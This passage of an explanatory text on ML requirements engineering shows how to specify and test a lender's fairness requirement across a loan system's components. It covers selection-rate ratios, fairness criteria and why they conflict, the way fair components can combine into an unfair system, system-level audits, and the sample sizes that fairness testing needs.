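| Scope | Data, model or system? | System, from the submitted application to the letter, including the reviewer |
| Measure | What will the team calculate? | The selection rate for women divided by the rate for men |
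| Threshold | Which values pass? | At least 0.90, including the lower end of the 95% confidence interval |
| Test population | Whose cases count? | A year's applicants who pass an affordability calculation, at least 5,000 of each sex |
| Evidence | What would convince an outsider? | Logged final decisions, and a calculation that someone outside the model team can repeat |
| Owner | Who answers for it? | The head of personal loans |
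| Trigger | When must the team check again? | Every quarter, and after any change to a model, a rule or the reviewers' instructions |

A requirement's source matters most when circumstances change. If this requirement came only from the old federal commentary on disparate impact, the lender might delete it now that regulators have retreated from that commentary. The customers' complaints are still a reason to keep the requirement.

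The measure here is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. Stakeholders may prefer another fairness measure, but the result of any measure depends heavily on the test population. If women who apply have lower incomes on average, a comparison of all applicants mixes the effect of income with the effect of unfair treatment. The lender therefore counts only applicants whose income, after living costs and existing debts, covers the instalment. This calculation must not use the credit model's own estimate, because the model's output would then determine who is included in its own test.

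The requirement needs to specify a sample size as well as a threshold. If 69% of 1,000 men and 64.6% of 1,000 women receive a loan, the ratio is 0.94, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.00, so a true ratio below 0.90 is still plausible. With 5,000 of each, the interval narrows to between 0.91 and 0.96, and the lender passes. To calculate the ratio, the lender also needs a lawful way to know or estimate each applicant's sex.

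### Dividing the requirement among the components

The product team has to decompose this requirement, because the model team controls only part of the process. In the loan system, an application either goes to a reviewer or receives an automatic decision, so a group's selection rate is

A = (1 − r) · a + r · v

where r is the share of the group's applications that go to a reviewer, a is the approval rate among automatic decisions, and v is the reviewers' approval rate. The product team could set these requirements on the parts:

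- **Fraud screen and referral rule:** the share of women sent to a reviewer exceeds the share of men by at most five percentage points.
- **Credit model and fixed rules:** among automatic decisions, the approval rate for women is at least 0.95 of the rate for men.
- **Reviewers:** among the cases they decide, the approval rate for women is at least 0.90 of the rate for men.
- **Logs:** each record includes the final decision and the stage that produced it.

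Suppose 10% of men go to a reviewer, the automatic stage approves 70% of the others, and reviewers approve 60% of the men they see. The selection rate for men is then 69%. If every part only just meets its requirement, the figures for women are 15%, 66.5% and 54%, which give a selection rate of 64.6%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.94, so the decomposition works.

However, it works only under these conditions. Suppose a new fraud model sends 30% of men and 35% of women to the reviewers, who are now overloaded and approve only 10% of the men and 9% of the women referred to them. Each part still meets its requirement, but the overall selection rates are 52% for men and 46.4% for women, and the ratio has fallen to 0.89. The volume of referrals was a domain assumption, so the product team should write it down, run a new check when referrals rise, and keep testing the whole system.

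The system-level requirement also has a gap, because it counts only submitted applications. A form that discouraged women from finishing would not affect the ratio.

### Finding the concerns

The lender's table starts from a concern that somebody already had, but several methods help teams find concerns that nobody has raised. SE-ML's *Specify Responsible AI Requirements Before Development Begins*, an entry in a catalogue of 57 engineering practices, recommends inventing personas for people whom the system could fail and writing user stories from their point of view. In one of its stories, a loan applicant from a historically under-served group expects the model's decision to be explainable and free from proxy discrimination, which is unequal treatment through a stand-in such as a postcode. The story is a useful start, but it combines two requirements and attributes the decision to the model,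 so the lender would have to split it and widen its scope beyond the model.

PerSpecML is a more systematic method. Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe it as a set of 59 concerns, attached to 28 tasks and grouped into five perspectives. A requirements engineer goes through the perspectives in a fixed order with the people who know about each one:

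1. System objectives, such as fewer defaults, and how the lender will recognise success.
2. User experience, including what a wrong prediction costs the user and how forcefully the system pushes people to follow the model.
3. Infrastructure, such as monitoring and the model's connection to the rest of the product.
4. The model, including its algorithm, its inputs and its performance measures.
5. The data, including their source, completeness and bias.

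For each concern, the group decides whether it applies, writes an entry in a template, and rates it as desirable, important or essential. A diagram links related concerns, such as the need for explanations and the choice of algorithm, which that need restricts. "Forcefulness" is a good prompt for the loan system because it leads the group to ask how freely a reviewer can depart from the score.

PerSpecML puts its main entries for fairness, explainability and privacy under the model perspective, and related entries on bias and anonymisation under the data perspective. The infrastructure perspective mentions fairness and privacy only as examples under "integration". This is a weakness, because a team that fills in the template as it stands could specify all three qualities for the model and leave out the reviewer and the letter.

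The researchers evaluated PerSpecML in three rounds. First, 68 professionals and students used an early version to specify a feature that would sort bank customers into good and bad payers. They rated it 3.7 out of 4 for usefulness and 3.1 for ease of use. Next, six practitioners examined specifications that the researchers had written for two already finished oil-refinery projects. One said his team had considered forcefulness only late, during validation. Finally, 14 practitioners at the Brazilian retailer Americanas used the method to specify two new systems. The three rounds collected opinions and observations but did not compare the resulting requirements with those of a team working without PerSpecML, so it remains unknown whether the method leads to better products.

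In 2025, a team used PerSpecML for six months on software that detects online fraud for EXA, a Brazilian security company. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* describes how the team combined PerSpecML with agile management, in which developers plan and deliver work in short cycles. The team kept one list of work for ordinary software and another for machine learning, which contained "data stories", such as obtaining more labelled messages, and "model stories", such as comparing algorithms. The team delivered three machine learning components, and its first working classifier of scam messages outperformed the company's existing one.

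Ten team members answered a questionnaire and two managers gave interviews. Most found the approach useful, and one data scientist said the early data checks revealed biases that could have ruined the project. But several people found the initial specification long, and it risked becoming a "dead document" that nobody opened again. The team also had trouble turning PerSpecML's concerns into tasks. The study has no comparison group, and its first author helped the team apply the method, so the results may depend partly on his involvement.

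A concern also needs a place in the documentation. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, propose sorting PerSpecML's concerns into three documents, which cover why the system exists, what it must do, and how engineers will build it. They have not yet evaluated the proposal. One of their sample entries states that the system must comply with the AI Act, which shows that a concern can be in the right document without being testable.

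### Selecting qualities and writing the requirement down

Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2024), in *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems*, start from types of quality, such as accuracy or fairness, and finish with individual requirements. Their framework has five steps, which a team can repeat or take in a different order:

1. Select the types of quality that matter for the product, and rank them.
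2. Define each type for this product, and decide which parts of the system it applies to.
3. Identify conflicts between the types and discuss them.
4. Build a catalogue of measures, with a formula for each type at each scope.
5. Fill in a template for each requirement.

The template has twelve fields: identifier, type of quality, definition of that quality, description, rationale, importance, scope, measure, target, conflicts with other requirements, source, and person responsible. It covers most of the ten points in the lender's table and adds two useful ones, importance and conflicts. But it has no fields for the affected people, the test population, the evidence, or the trigger for a new check.

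The researchers' example shows the problem with leaving out the test population. It requires a car's lane-detection model to work on all road types and reach an F-score of 99.99999%, but it does not name a dataset. The F-score is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of reported lanes that are real and recall R is the share of real lanes that the model finds. Confirming such a low error rate would take tens of millions of labelled lane markings.

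Habibullah and colleagues discussed the framework with five practitioners in four interviews of about an hour each. All five saw a need for it, and nobody wanted to remove a step. Three said that filling in the template for every requirement would take too long, and two thought the framework better suited to a new product than to continuous small changes. The practitioners also asked for clearer roles and for links between a general quality and the specific requirements derived from it. Nobody had yet used the framework on a project, so the interviews don't show whether it works in practice.

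The quality model by Lewis and colleagues covers a narrower step, the transfer of requirements from the product team to the model team. It lists 30 attributes in seven categories, and an engineer can test each attribute on a component. The two teams go through the list and ask what the system needs from the model. For the loan system, fairness leads to the 0.95 ratio for automatic decisions. Explainability might lead to a requirement that the credit model return the factors behind each score, so that the letter can give them as reasons. Monitorability might require the model to output the data needed for the quarterly check. *MLTE*, a free testing tool, includes the list and at least one sample test for every attribute.

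The model relies on judgements about which attributes apply to a component. The four team members who made these judgements at first agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and they settled their differences by discussion. In a survey of 22 practitioners, all agreed that considering such attributes reveals more problems before release. They placed explainability among the five least important attributes to test. This may be because they were thinking about components, while the people who most need explanations deal with the finished product. The researchers have not yet studied how teams use the model within the tool.

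### What technical standards supply

Standards give teams a shared vocabulary and, in some cases, legal reassurance. The main standard for product quality is ISO/IEC 25059, which extends the general software standard ISO/IEC 25010 to AI systems. CEN, a European standards body, adopted the 2023 edition without changes in August 2024 (CEN, *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024*, 2024). A team can check its requirements against the characteristics in the standard to find any characteristics it has missed.

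The 2023 edition added characteristics such as user controllability, robustness, transparency and intervenability (whether people can step in). It also changed the definition of functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances" (quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*). None of the added characteristics is called fairness, explainability or privacy. The closest to fairness is "societal and ethical risk mitigation", which applies to the product in use, and explanations fit best under transparency. Privacy overlaps with confidentiality, which the general standard covers under security. A lender working only from the list of characteristics could easily overlook fairness.

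The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, adds environmental sustainability and a set of qualities for AI services, but still has no separate characteristic for fairness. National standards bodies voted on it between December 2025 and March 2026. ISO lists it as under development with voting closed, while arc42 already refers to a final draft. CEN's record gives a publication date of July 2027, so as of December 2026 the 2023 edition is still the one to use. Its companion, ISO/IEC TS 25058, which ISO is also revising, supplies measures for the characteristics, but the company chooses the threshold and test population.

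The European standards for the AI Act have a different function, which is to help companies show that they comply with the Act. After CEN and its sister body CENELEC publish a standard, the European Commission checks it against the Act and may list it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that listing gives the standard a "presumption of conformity". A company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

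In October 2025, the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up this work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first result, EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, on 30 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published a Commission decision.

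A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for planning, checking and correcting its work. EN 18286 applies to providers of AI systems in any sector, so it cannot specify which ratio of selection rates is acceptable for a lender. A lender could have sound procedures for approving requirements and still approve a poor one. The European standards on subjects such as data quality, bias and human oversight will be more relevant to the content of requirements, but none had appeared when CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286.

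### Where to record the requirement

Teams record requirements in several documents and tools, each with its own readers. These include model cards, which Google researchers proposed in 2019 as short descriptions of trained models, and issue trackers, where developers list and discuss tasks.

| Document | What it holds well | What it usually lacks | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | All ten points, and links between system and component requirements | Current test results | Product team, model team, auditors |
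| Model card | One model's intended use, test data and results by group | The rest of the system, and the reason for a threshold | Data scientists, companies that reuse the model |
| Impact assessment | Legal source, affected people, possible harms and safeguards | Exact measures and test data | Compliance staff, regulators |
| Issue tracker | Tasks, owners, deadlines and the discussion of a change | A clear statement of what applies today | Developers, product managers |
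| Executable test suite | Measures, thresholds, test data and results for each version | Legal reasons, affected people, and matters that need human judgement | Engineers, and the software that controls releases |

No single document suits everyone, because a lawyer will not read test code and an automatic release check cannot use an impact assessment. The lender could give the fairness requirement an identifier, such as FAIR-01, and use it in all five documents. One document should also be the authority for each entry. Otherwise, the specification may require a ratio of 0.90 while the test code accepts 0.80, and in practice the product will follow the code.

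### When the test suite is the specification

Teams that work with language models often go further and treat an evaluation suite as the requirement itself. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* defines such a specification as

𝒮 = (D, {mⱼ}, {τⱼ})

where D is a curated set of test cases, each mⱼ is a measure, such as accuracy or a fairness gap, and each τⱼ is the threshold for that measure. A configuration c of the system is acceptable if its behaviour B(c) meets every threshold:

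mⱼ(B(c), D) ≤ τⱼ for all j

The sign ≤ means "no worse than", since a high value is good for some measures and bad for others. The configuration consists of the code, the data, the definitions of the model's inputs, the trained model, any prompt, and the computing environment. A change to any of these requires a new run, even if nobody has retrained the model. Because the team judges from a sample, it also has to limit the probability of accepting an unacceptable configuration. The lender's minimum of 5,000 applicants of each sex serves this purpose.

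The practice suits language models because many different outputs can be correct and because the customer usually has no control over training. Suppose the lender has a language model draft its refusal letters. Its suite might contain 400 past refusals for which staff have recorded the true reasons. The scoring rules could require each letter to state all the reasons recorded for that refusal and no others, and the threshold could be 99% of letters. If a second language model does the scoring, the lender also has to compare its scores with those of people. Every change to the cases, rules or threshold creates a new version of the suite, so the lender can later tell which version a given drafting model passed.

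A suite like this is precise and hard to ignore, but it covers only the situations in its test cases. If none of the 400 refusals involved a joint application, the suite doesn't test letters to couples, even if the result is perfect. Developers who run the same cases hundreds of times may also end up tuning the prompt to those cases, so the lender should keep some hidden from them.

The more basic problem is that a suite is part of the specification S in the formula D, S ⊨ R. The requirement R is that refused applicants learn the real reasons. If the lender deletes R and keeps only the suite, it can no longer tell whether the suite tests the right thing. The lender therefore has to keep the written requirement, even if it is only a few lines long and refers to the suite for its measure and threshold.

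### Setting thresholds before a model exists

A serious objection to writing testable requirements is that nobody can know in advance how well a model will perform, so a team may set a threshold that is impossible to meet or too low to have any effect. SE-ML accepts this premise and recommends treating the first specification as "a hypothesis to be validated, not a contract to be executed". PerSpecML similarly marks with an E the concerns that a team can settle only after experiments, such as the choice of algorithm.

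The objection applies mainly to the threshold, the only one of the ten points in the lender's table that depends much on what a model can achieve. Even the threshold can be based on something other than the model. If the loan officers who used to decide these applications had a ratio of 0.91, the lender has a good reason to reject a system that does clearly worse.

A team can also set thresholds in stages. The EXA project used "Layers of Done", milestones that each have their own measures and acceptance criteria. The first layer was a stand-in that returned outputs in the right format, so that other developers could begin work before a model existed. A later layer was a model good enough to deploy and test a business idea. The lender could accept a ratio of 0.85 while it tries the system on past applications and require 0.90 before the system decides any real ones, because a lower threshold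 is harmless only as long as nobody's loan depends on it.

The main danger of provisional thresholds is that teams will adjust them to match whatever the model achieves. If the first test gives a ratio of 0.86, lowering the requirement to 0.85 is much easier than rebuilding the credit model. SE-ML advises teams to track changes to these requirements as rigorously as changes to functional ones. The lender's record of each change should contain the old and new values, the date, the reason, the test results known at the time, and the name of an approver outside the model team. An auditor can then tell whether the lender corrected a threshold because of new evidence or lowered it to get a release through.

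A requirement is harder to revise when another company has to meet it. The lender cannot treat its agreement with the fraud-model supplier as provisional, because the supplier will deliver what the contract specifies. The lender could instead agree on a minimum that the supplier can already demonstrate, and on a date to renegotiate it once both companies have results from the lender's own applicants.

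## How to specify and test fairness when fair components can make an unfair system

The lender's fairness requirement compares how often women and men get a loan, counting only applicants who can afford one. The product team could have chosen another measure, and the same decisions might then have got the opposite result. Whichever measure the team chooses, every component can pass a fairness test that the loan system as a whole fails.

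### What each fairness measure commits a team to

Four rates summarise how the lender's decisions turn out for a group of applicants:

- s, the selection rate, is the share of all applicants who get a loan.
- t, the true positive rate, is the share who get a loan among those who would repay it.
- f, the false positive rate, is the share who get a loan among those who would default.
- q, the precision, is the share who repay among those who get a loan.

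The usual criteria for fairness between groups require one or two of these rates to be equal for groups a and b.

| Criterion | Formula | What the lender commits itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | s_a = s_b | Lending to the same share of each group, even if the groups differ in how often they repay |
| Equal opportunity | t_a = t_b | Giving people who would repay the same chance of a loan, whatever their group |
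| Equalised odds | t_a = t_b and f_a = f_b | Making both kinds of mistake equally often in each group |
| Predictive parity | q_a = q_b | Taking the same risk, on average, with the approved applicants of each group |

Requirements normally allow some difference between the groups. The best-known limit is the "four-fifths rule" from hiring guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to *Building Fair Products*, slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Machine Learning in Production course, a procedure has an adverse impact under this rule if a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The employer must then justify the procedure as a business necessity. Elsewhere the figure has less authority. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies it outside lending only as a research convention, and Galdón-Clavell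 (2026) notes in *Applied and Filtered* that EU and Spanish law contain no equivalent number. A lender that writes 0.80 into a requirement therefore needs its own reason for choosing that number.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. In the version that Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use, people who are similar for the task must have similar chances of each outcome:

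|p_u − p_v| ≤ d(u, v)

Here p_u and p_v are the chances that applicants u and v get a loan, and d(u, v) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much they differ in their ability to repay. If d is 0.05, their chances may differ by at most five percentage points. Someone has to define d for every pair of applicants, which Dwork and Ilvento consider the main practical barrier. A strict cut-off breaks the rule, because the lender approves one applicant and refuses another who is barely less likely to repay. To comply, the lender would have to decide partly at random near the cut-off.

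*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version, in which two people whose data differ only in protected characteristics must get the same decision. This is easy to test, but a system can pass by ignoring protected characteristics and still discriminate through a proxy. The paper's example is Amazon's free-delivery software, which in 2016 left out some African American neighbourhoods although it did not use customers' ethnicity.

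Machine Learning in Production offers a rule of thumb for choosing between error rates. If a decision punishes people, the team should compare how often the system wrongly penalises each group, and if it helps people, how often the system wrongly denies them help. Two components of the same product can therefore need different measures. A loan helps the applicant, so the rule favours equal opportunity for the credit model. A fraud flag is closer to a punishment, because it exposes an honest applicant to suspicion and delay, so the lender should compare how often the fraud screen flags honest people in each group.

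The lender cannot calculate t, which equal opportunity requires, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender's requirement uses the affordability calculation as a stand-in for repayment. This is a form of conditional parity, meaning equal selection rates among people with the same qualification. The stand-in can itself be unfair. Ramadan and colleagues cite a 2019 study of US hospital software that used past healthcare costs to measure patients' need for extra care. The software underestimated how ill Black patients were, compared with equally sick white patients. A fairness test that also used costs to measure need could have missed this.

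### Why the group criteria conflict

Let b be a group's base rate, the share of its applicants who would repay. The group's selection rate is then

s = b · t + (1 − b) · f

Suppose the credit model meets equalised odds, so that t and f are the same for both groups. Subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

s_a − s_b = (b_a − b_b)(t − f)

If the base rates differ, the selection rates can match only when t = f. People who would default are then as likely to get a loan as people who would repay, which makes the model useless to a lender. Precision also differs, because q = b · t / s rises with the base rate whenever the model approves some people who would default.

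Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants over 30, 800 of whom would repay, and 1,000 younger applicants, 600 of whom would repay. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Over 30 | 30 and under |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved and would default | 40 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 76% | 62% |
| Precision | 95% | 87% |

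The model satisfies equalised odds exactly, but its selection-rate ratio is only 0.82. If the lender approved more of the younger applicants to raise the ratio, the error rates would no longer match.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, software that US judges used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that its error rates differed between racial groups. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that it was fair because its predictions were equally precise for each group. Both could be right, because the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differed. A model can have equal precision and equal error rates across groups only if those reoffending rates are equal or the model makes no false positives. Better data can reduce the errors but rarely removes them. Someone therefore has to decide which inequality is acceptable, and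 the model team has no special authority to decide this for everyone else.

### What a verifiable fairness requirement must name

Ramadan and colleagues discuss a requirement that a loan system must ensure "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Nobody can test this, because it specifies neither a measure of fair treatment nor what belongs to a financial background. The researchers propose that a fairness requirement name at least four things:

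1. The people it protects. For the lender, these are applicants for a personal loan.
2. The protected characteristics that should not distinguish between them in this context, such as sex.
3. The attributes that the system may use even if this disadvantages a protected group. The lender could list income, living costs and existing debts.
4. The notion of fairness, such as equal selection rates among applicants who pass the affordability calculation.

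The list of justified attributes is a useful addition to the lender's ten points. Without it, two testers could disagree about whether a lower approval rate for part-time workers is a defect or a consequence of their income. But the four items do not include a threshold, a test population or a sample size, so a requirement with only these four is not ready for testing.

The same paper gives an example of two components that each look defensible. A bank's first model checks customers' identities and assesses the risk of money laundering. It uses nationality, place of birth and residency, which the law on money laundering justifies. The bank then passes the resulting risk score to a second model, which sets credit lines for new customers. Nationality now influences credit, although the credit model does not take it as a direct input. The lender would create the same problem by feeding the supplier's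 fraud score into its own credit model, and could not detect it in its own data if the supplier did not reveal what went into the score.

Ramadan and colleagues propose checking the design for such paths before anyone trains a model. An engineer would treat each model as a black box and trace where protected attributes and their proxies flow. In another of their examples, a loan system sends applicants with an income above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is a proxy for age, younger and older applicants tend to go to different models. The check takes little effort and can be done early, but it can only show that a path exists, not how much it matters. Since income is related to age almost everywhere, the check would raise many alarms, and engineers would have to sort them using the list of justified attributes. The researchers also planned to generate test cases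 from the design, but they had not yet built these tools when they published the paper.

### How fair components make an unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento proved that components that are each fair on their own can be unfair when combined. Their main example is a web page with space for one advert. Two advertisers, one selling household goods and one offering jobs, decide separately whether to bid for the space when someone visits. If both bid, the household advert wins.

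Consider two visitors, u and v, who are equally qualified for the job. The job advertiser treats them identically and bids for each with probability p'. The household advertiser bids with probabilities p_u and p_v, which may differ because one visitor is more likely to buy. A visitor sees the job advert only if the job advertiser bids and the household advertiser does not:

Chance for u = (1 − p_u) · p'

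Chance for v = (1 − p_v) · p'

Difference = p' · (p_v − p_u)

Let p' = 0.5, p_u = 0.6 and p_v = 0.2. Then u sees the job advert with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and v with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Although u and v are equally qualified, v is twice as likely to see the advert. The job advertiser bid equally for both, and the household advertiser may have had a legitimate reason to distinguish between them, so an audit of either advertiser alone would find nothing wrong.

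The general theorem is that, for any two tasks on which people differ by degrees and any rule for settling conflicts between the tasks, some classifiers are individually fair when used alone but unfair when used together. The theorem does not imply that every combination fails, but Dwork and Ilvento argue that failures are common in practice. They cite field research in which job adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached women and men unevenly because other advertisers paid more for women's attention.

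Loan decisions more often have stages in sequence. Suppose a lender requires applicants to pass an eligibility check and then a credit check. At each stage, 50% of the men and 40% of the women who reach it pass, so each stage has a selection-rate ratio of 0.80 and satisfies the four-fifths rule. Over both stages, 25% of men and 16% of women get a loan, a ratio of 0.64. The ratios multiply when each rate counts only the people who reach that stage. For a final ratio of 0.80, two stages with equal ratios would each need a ratio of about 0.89, and three would each need about 0.93.

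Multiplying the two stages' ratios can give the wrong answer if the teams test each stage separately on all applicants. If the same people would pass both stages, the second stage removes nobody and the ratio stays at 0.80. If the stages tend to exclude different people, the result can be worse than 0.64. The lender can't tell from the separate results which case applies, so it has to follow the same applicants through both stages.

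Extra chances can also create unfairness. Dwork and Ilvento consider people who need only one acceptance, such as applicants who ask several banks for a loan. If one person has a 50% chance at each of two banks and another has a 1% chance at each, their chances of getting at least one loan are 75% and about 2%. The gap grows from 49 points to 73, although each bank respected the permitted difference. Selection rates for groups can also diverge. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance, while half of the other group has a 100% chance and half has a 50% chance. Both groups have a 75% selection rate on the first attempt, but after two independent attempts the rates are 93.75% and 87.5%. A lender that lets people reapply should therefore decide whether its requirement applies to each application or to an applicant's chances across all attempts.

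Fixing such a gap for a broad group can hide harm to a smaller group within it. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, household advertisers compete hardest for new mothers. A job advertiser notices that it reaches too few women and raises its bids for all women. It soon reaches as many women as men, but nearly all of the additional women have no young children, because the household advertisers still outbid it for mothers. The job advertiser may have no data on parenthood that would reveal the problem.

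### How unfair-looking components make a fair system

An unfair component can also be part of a fair system. In the advert example, u is free for the job advertiser 40% of the time and v 80% of the time. Suppose the job advertiser knows this and halves its probability of bidding for v when v is free, from 0.5 to 0.25, but still bids for u with probability 0.5. Each of them now sees the job advert with probability 0.2. An auditor who tested the new rule without considering the earlier stage would wrongly conclude that the system shows the job advert to u more often than to v.

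This kind of correction is fragile because the job advertiser has to know how often each person reaches it, and the rule becomes unfair as soon as the household advertiser changes its behaviour. The correction also equalises the chances by lowering v's without raising u's. A lender that made such corrections by sex would also risk a claim of disparate treatment.

Dwork and Ilvento's more robust remedy is called RandomizeThenClassify. The system first picks one task at random, using the same probabilities for everyone, and then runs only that task's classifier. If it picks each advertiser's task half the time, u and v each see the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The advertisers need not coordinate or change their own rules, and a platform can run the procedure for them. The drawback is that people see fewer adverts. The chance of seeing any advert falls from 80% to 55% for u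 and from 60% to 35% for v.

The remedy works when tasks compete for one place, such as when the lender's website can show either a loan offer or a savings offer. It does not suit a sequence of necessary checks, because the lender must check for both fraud and creditworthiness and cannot pick one at random.

Correcting one well-chosen component may also be enough. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies systems in which a language model answers questions from documents found by a search component. It improves the fairness of the final output by changing only the reranker, which reorders the documents before the language model reads them. It leaves the search component unchanged because no later stage can recover a document that the search has left out. Similarly, a reviewer in the loan system can correct a low score in a borderline case, but not an automatic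 refusal that never reaches her.

### Component tests and system tests

Most available tools test components. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined code repositories that use fairness libraries. Of these, 67% applied them to data, 63% before training a model and 43% after evaluating one, and many did so at more than one stage. These tests are worth running because they help locate the cause of a problem. But they cannot cover a reviewer or a fixed rule whose decisions are not in the data, so the lender also needs a system-level version of each test.

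| Test | On a component | On the whole loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Disaggregated metrics | The credit model's error rates for each group | Final selection rates for each group, also split by loan size, age and type of employment |
| Paired test cases | Two records that differ only in a protected attribute or a proxy | Two complete applications that differ only in, say, the first name |
| Replay | The new model's scores for past applications | Past applications sent through every stage, including review |
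| Human review | Reviewers' approval rates for each group | The change in final outcomes when reviewers see the score |
| Monitoring | Changes in the scores and in the model's inputs | The selection-rate ratio, the share of cases sent to review, and complaints |

The result of a paired-case test can depend on whether it covers only the credit model or the whole system. If the model does not receive the applicant's sex, changing the sex on a record cannot change the score, so the model passes automatically. But a reviewer may see a first name or a gap in employment for parental leave, which may suggest the applicant's sex. To test the whole system, the paired applications must include these details, and the reviewers must not know which cases are tests.

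Replay is hard for a system that includes people, because the logs contain reviewers' decisions only for the cases that the old system sent to them. If a new fraud model refers different applicants, someone has to review those cases without knowing the original outcome.

Human review also needs testing. Machine Learning in Production advises asking whether reviewers have enough information, context and time to detect a biased output, and warns that reviewers may be biased too. The lender could give reviewers past applications and show the model's score on a randomly chosen half. If showing the score lowers approvals more for women than for men with similar finances, the review is passing on the model's bias or adding to it.

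Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, is the most detailed recent example of a whole-process audit. The agency uses a third-party platform to find candidates for employers. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022. The process has seven stages, from receiving a vacancy to handing over a shortlist, and combines the platform's filters with decisions by the agency's analysts.

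Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less balanced. For jobs in the middle salary band, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time jobs. In real estate and architecture, women were 27% of the candidates the platform matched but under 15% of those shortlisted.

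According to Galdón-Clavell, an audit of the model's output would find the overall parity. An end-to-end test that reported one overall figure would also have missed the disparities, because hiring is the last stage of the process. The lender should therefore test the final outcome and break down the results by stage and by type of loan.

The audit could not establish what caused the disparities because the vendor did not disclose how its platform matches and ranks candidates, the analysts kept no record of their search terms, and the data contained nothing on qualifications. A quarter of the records also lacked the candidate's gender. Galdón-Clavell works for a firm that audits AI systems and so has an interest in her conclusion that organisations need continuous evaluation. Her evidence for it is still substantial, because the gap in shortlisting between men and women fell from about 6.5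 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022 without any documented retraining or deliberate intervention.

Shortlisting rates for everyone halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would shrink the gap to a little over three points. The rest of the improvement might be real progress or a change in who applied. The lender's gap in percentage points could also shrink simply because the lender refuses more people, so it should monitor the ratio alongside the gap.

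### Why sample size belongs in the requirement

A test on too few people can pass an unfair system by chance. Suppose the lender approves about 30% of applicants and compares two groups of n people each. The 95% margin of error on the gap between their approval rates is approximately

1.96 · √(2 · 0.3 · 0.7 / n)

With 400 people per group, the margin is about 6 percentage points. If the test found a 30% approval rate in both groups, true rates of 30% and 24%, a ratio of 0.80, would still be plausible. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,000 people per group. Even then, the test would detect a true gap of 2 points only about half the time. To detect it with 80% probability, the lender would need roughly 8,200 people per group.

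Comparing error rates requires still larger samples because each rate uses only some of the cases. Equal opportunity, for example, counts only people who would repay. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for medical risk models, simulated tests for a gap of 0.05 in error rates. The tests detected the gap 73% of the time with 8,000 patients per group and 88% of the time with 12,000. All 78 patient groups in its benchmark had fewer than 8,000 patients. The median group had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

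Even extreme treatment of a very small group may not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how large a disparity must be for a test to detect it in a group of a given size. For example, if the lender refuses 70% of all applicants, it would refuse all eight members of a group about 6% of the time by chance, so a test at the usual 5% level would find no evidence of unfairness.

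*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such a group as unresolved, not as passed. In its simulations, a test confirmed the same artificial gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people, the smallest size, and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends reporting the raw gap, its confidence interval, the number of people, and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If harm seems likely in a group too small to test, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the features a model uses, the structure of the decision procedure, and documented practice. For the lender, this could mean reading every refusal in the group.

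Barcelona Activa's data include such a case. The agency shortlisted 3.5% of candidates in the "non-binary or other" category, compared with 11.9% of men. However, that category had only 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell found that chance was unlikely to explain the difference, but described the result as indicative because the size of the difference is uncertain.

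A result close to the threshold can even depend on how a computer stores numbers. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran identical models in different numerical formats and repeated the fairness tests, which had a threshold of 0.05 for the gap. The format changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts where the confidence interval contained the threshold, and none of the 43 where the interval lay entirely on one side. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, but it supports the rule that a verdict should be "pass" or "fail" only when the whole interval is on one side of the threshold, and "unresolved" otherwise.

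The lender's requirement already sets a minimum sample for each sex. For smaller groups, it should also specify what to do after an unresolved result, such as pooling several quarters or reviewing cases by hand. It should count people rather than applications, because repeated applications from one person add less information than applications from new people. If the lender tests many groups, it should expect some false alarms. At a 5% significance level, about four of 78 fairly treated groups would fail by chance.

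### Systems of several language-model agents

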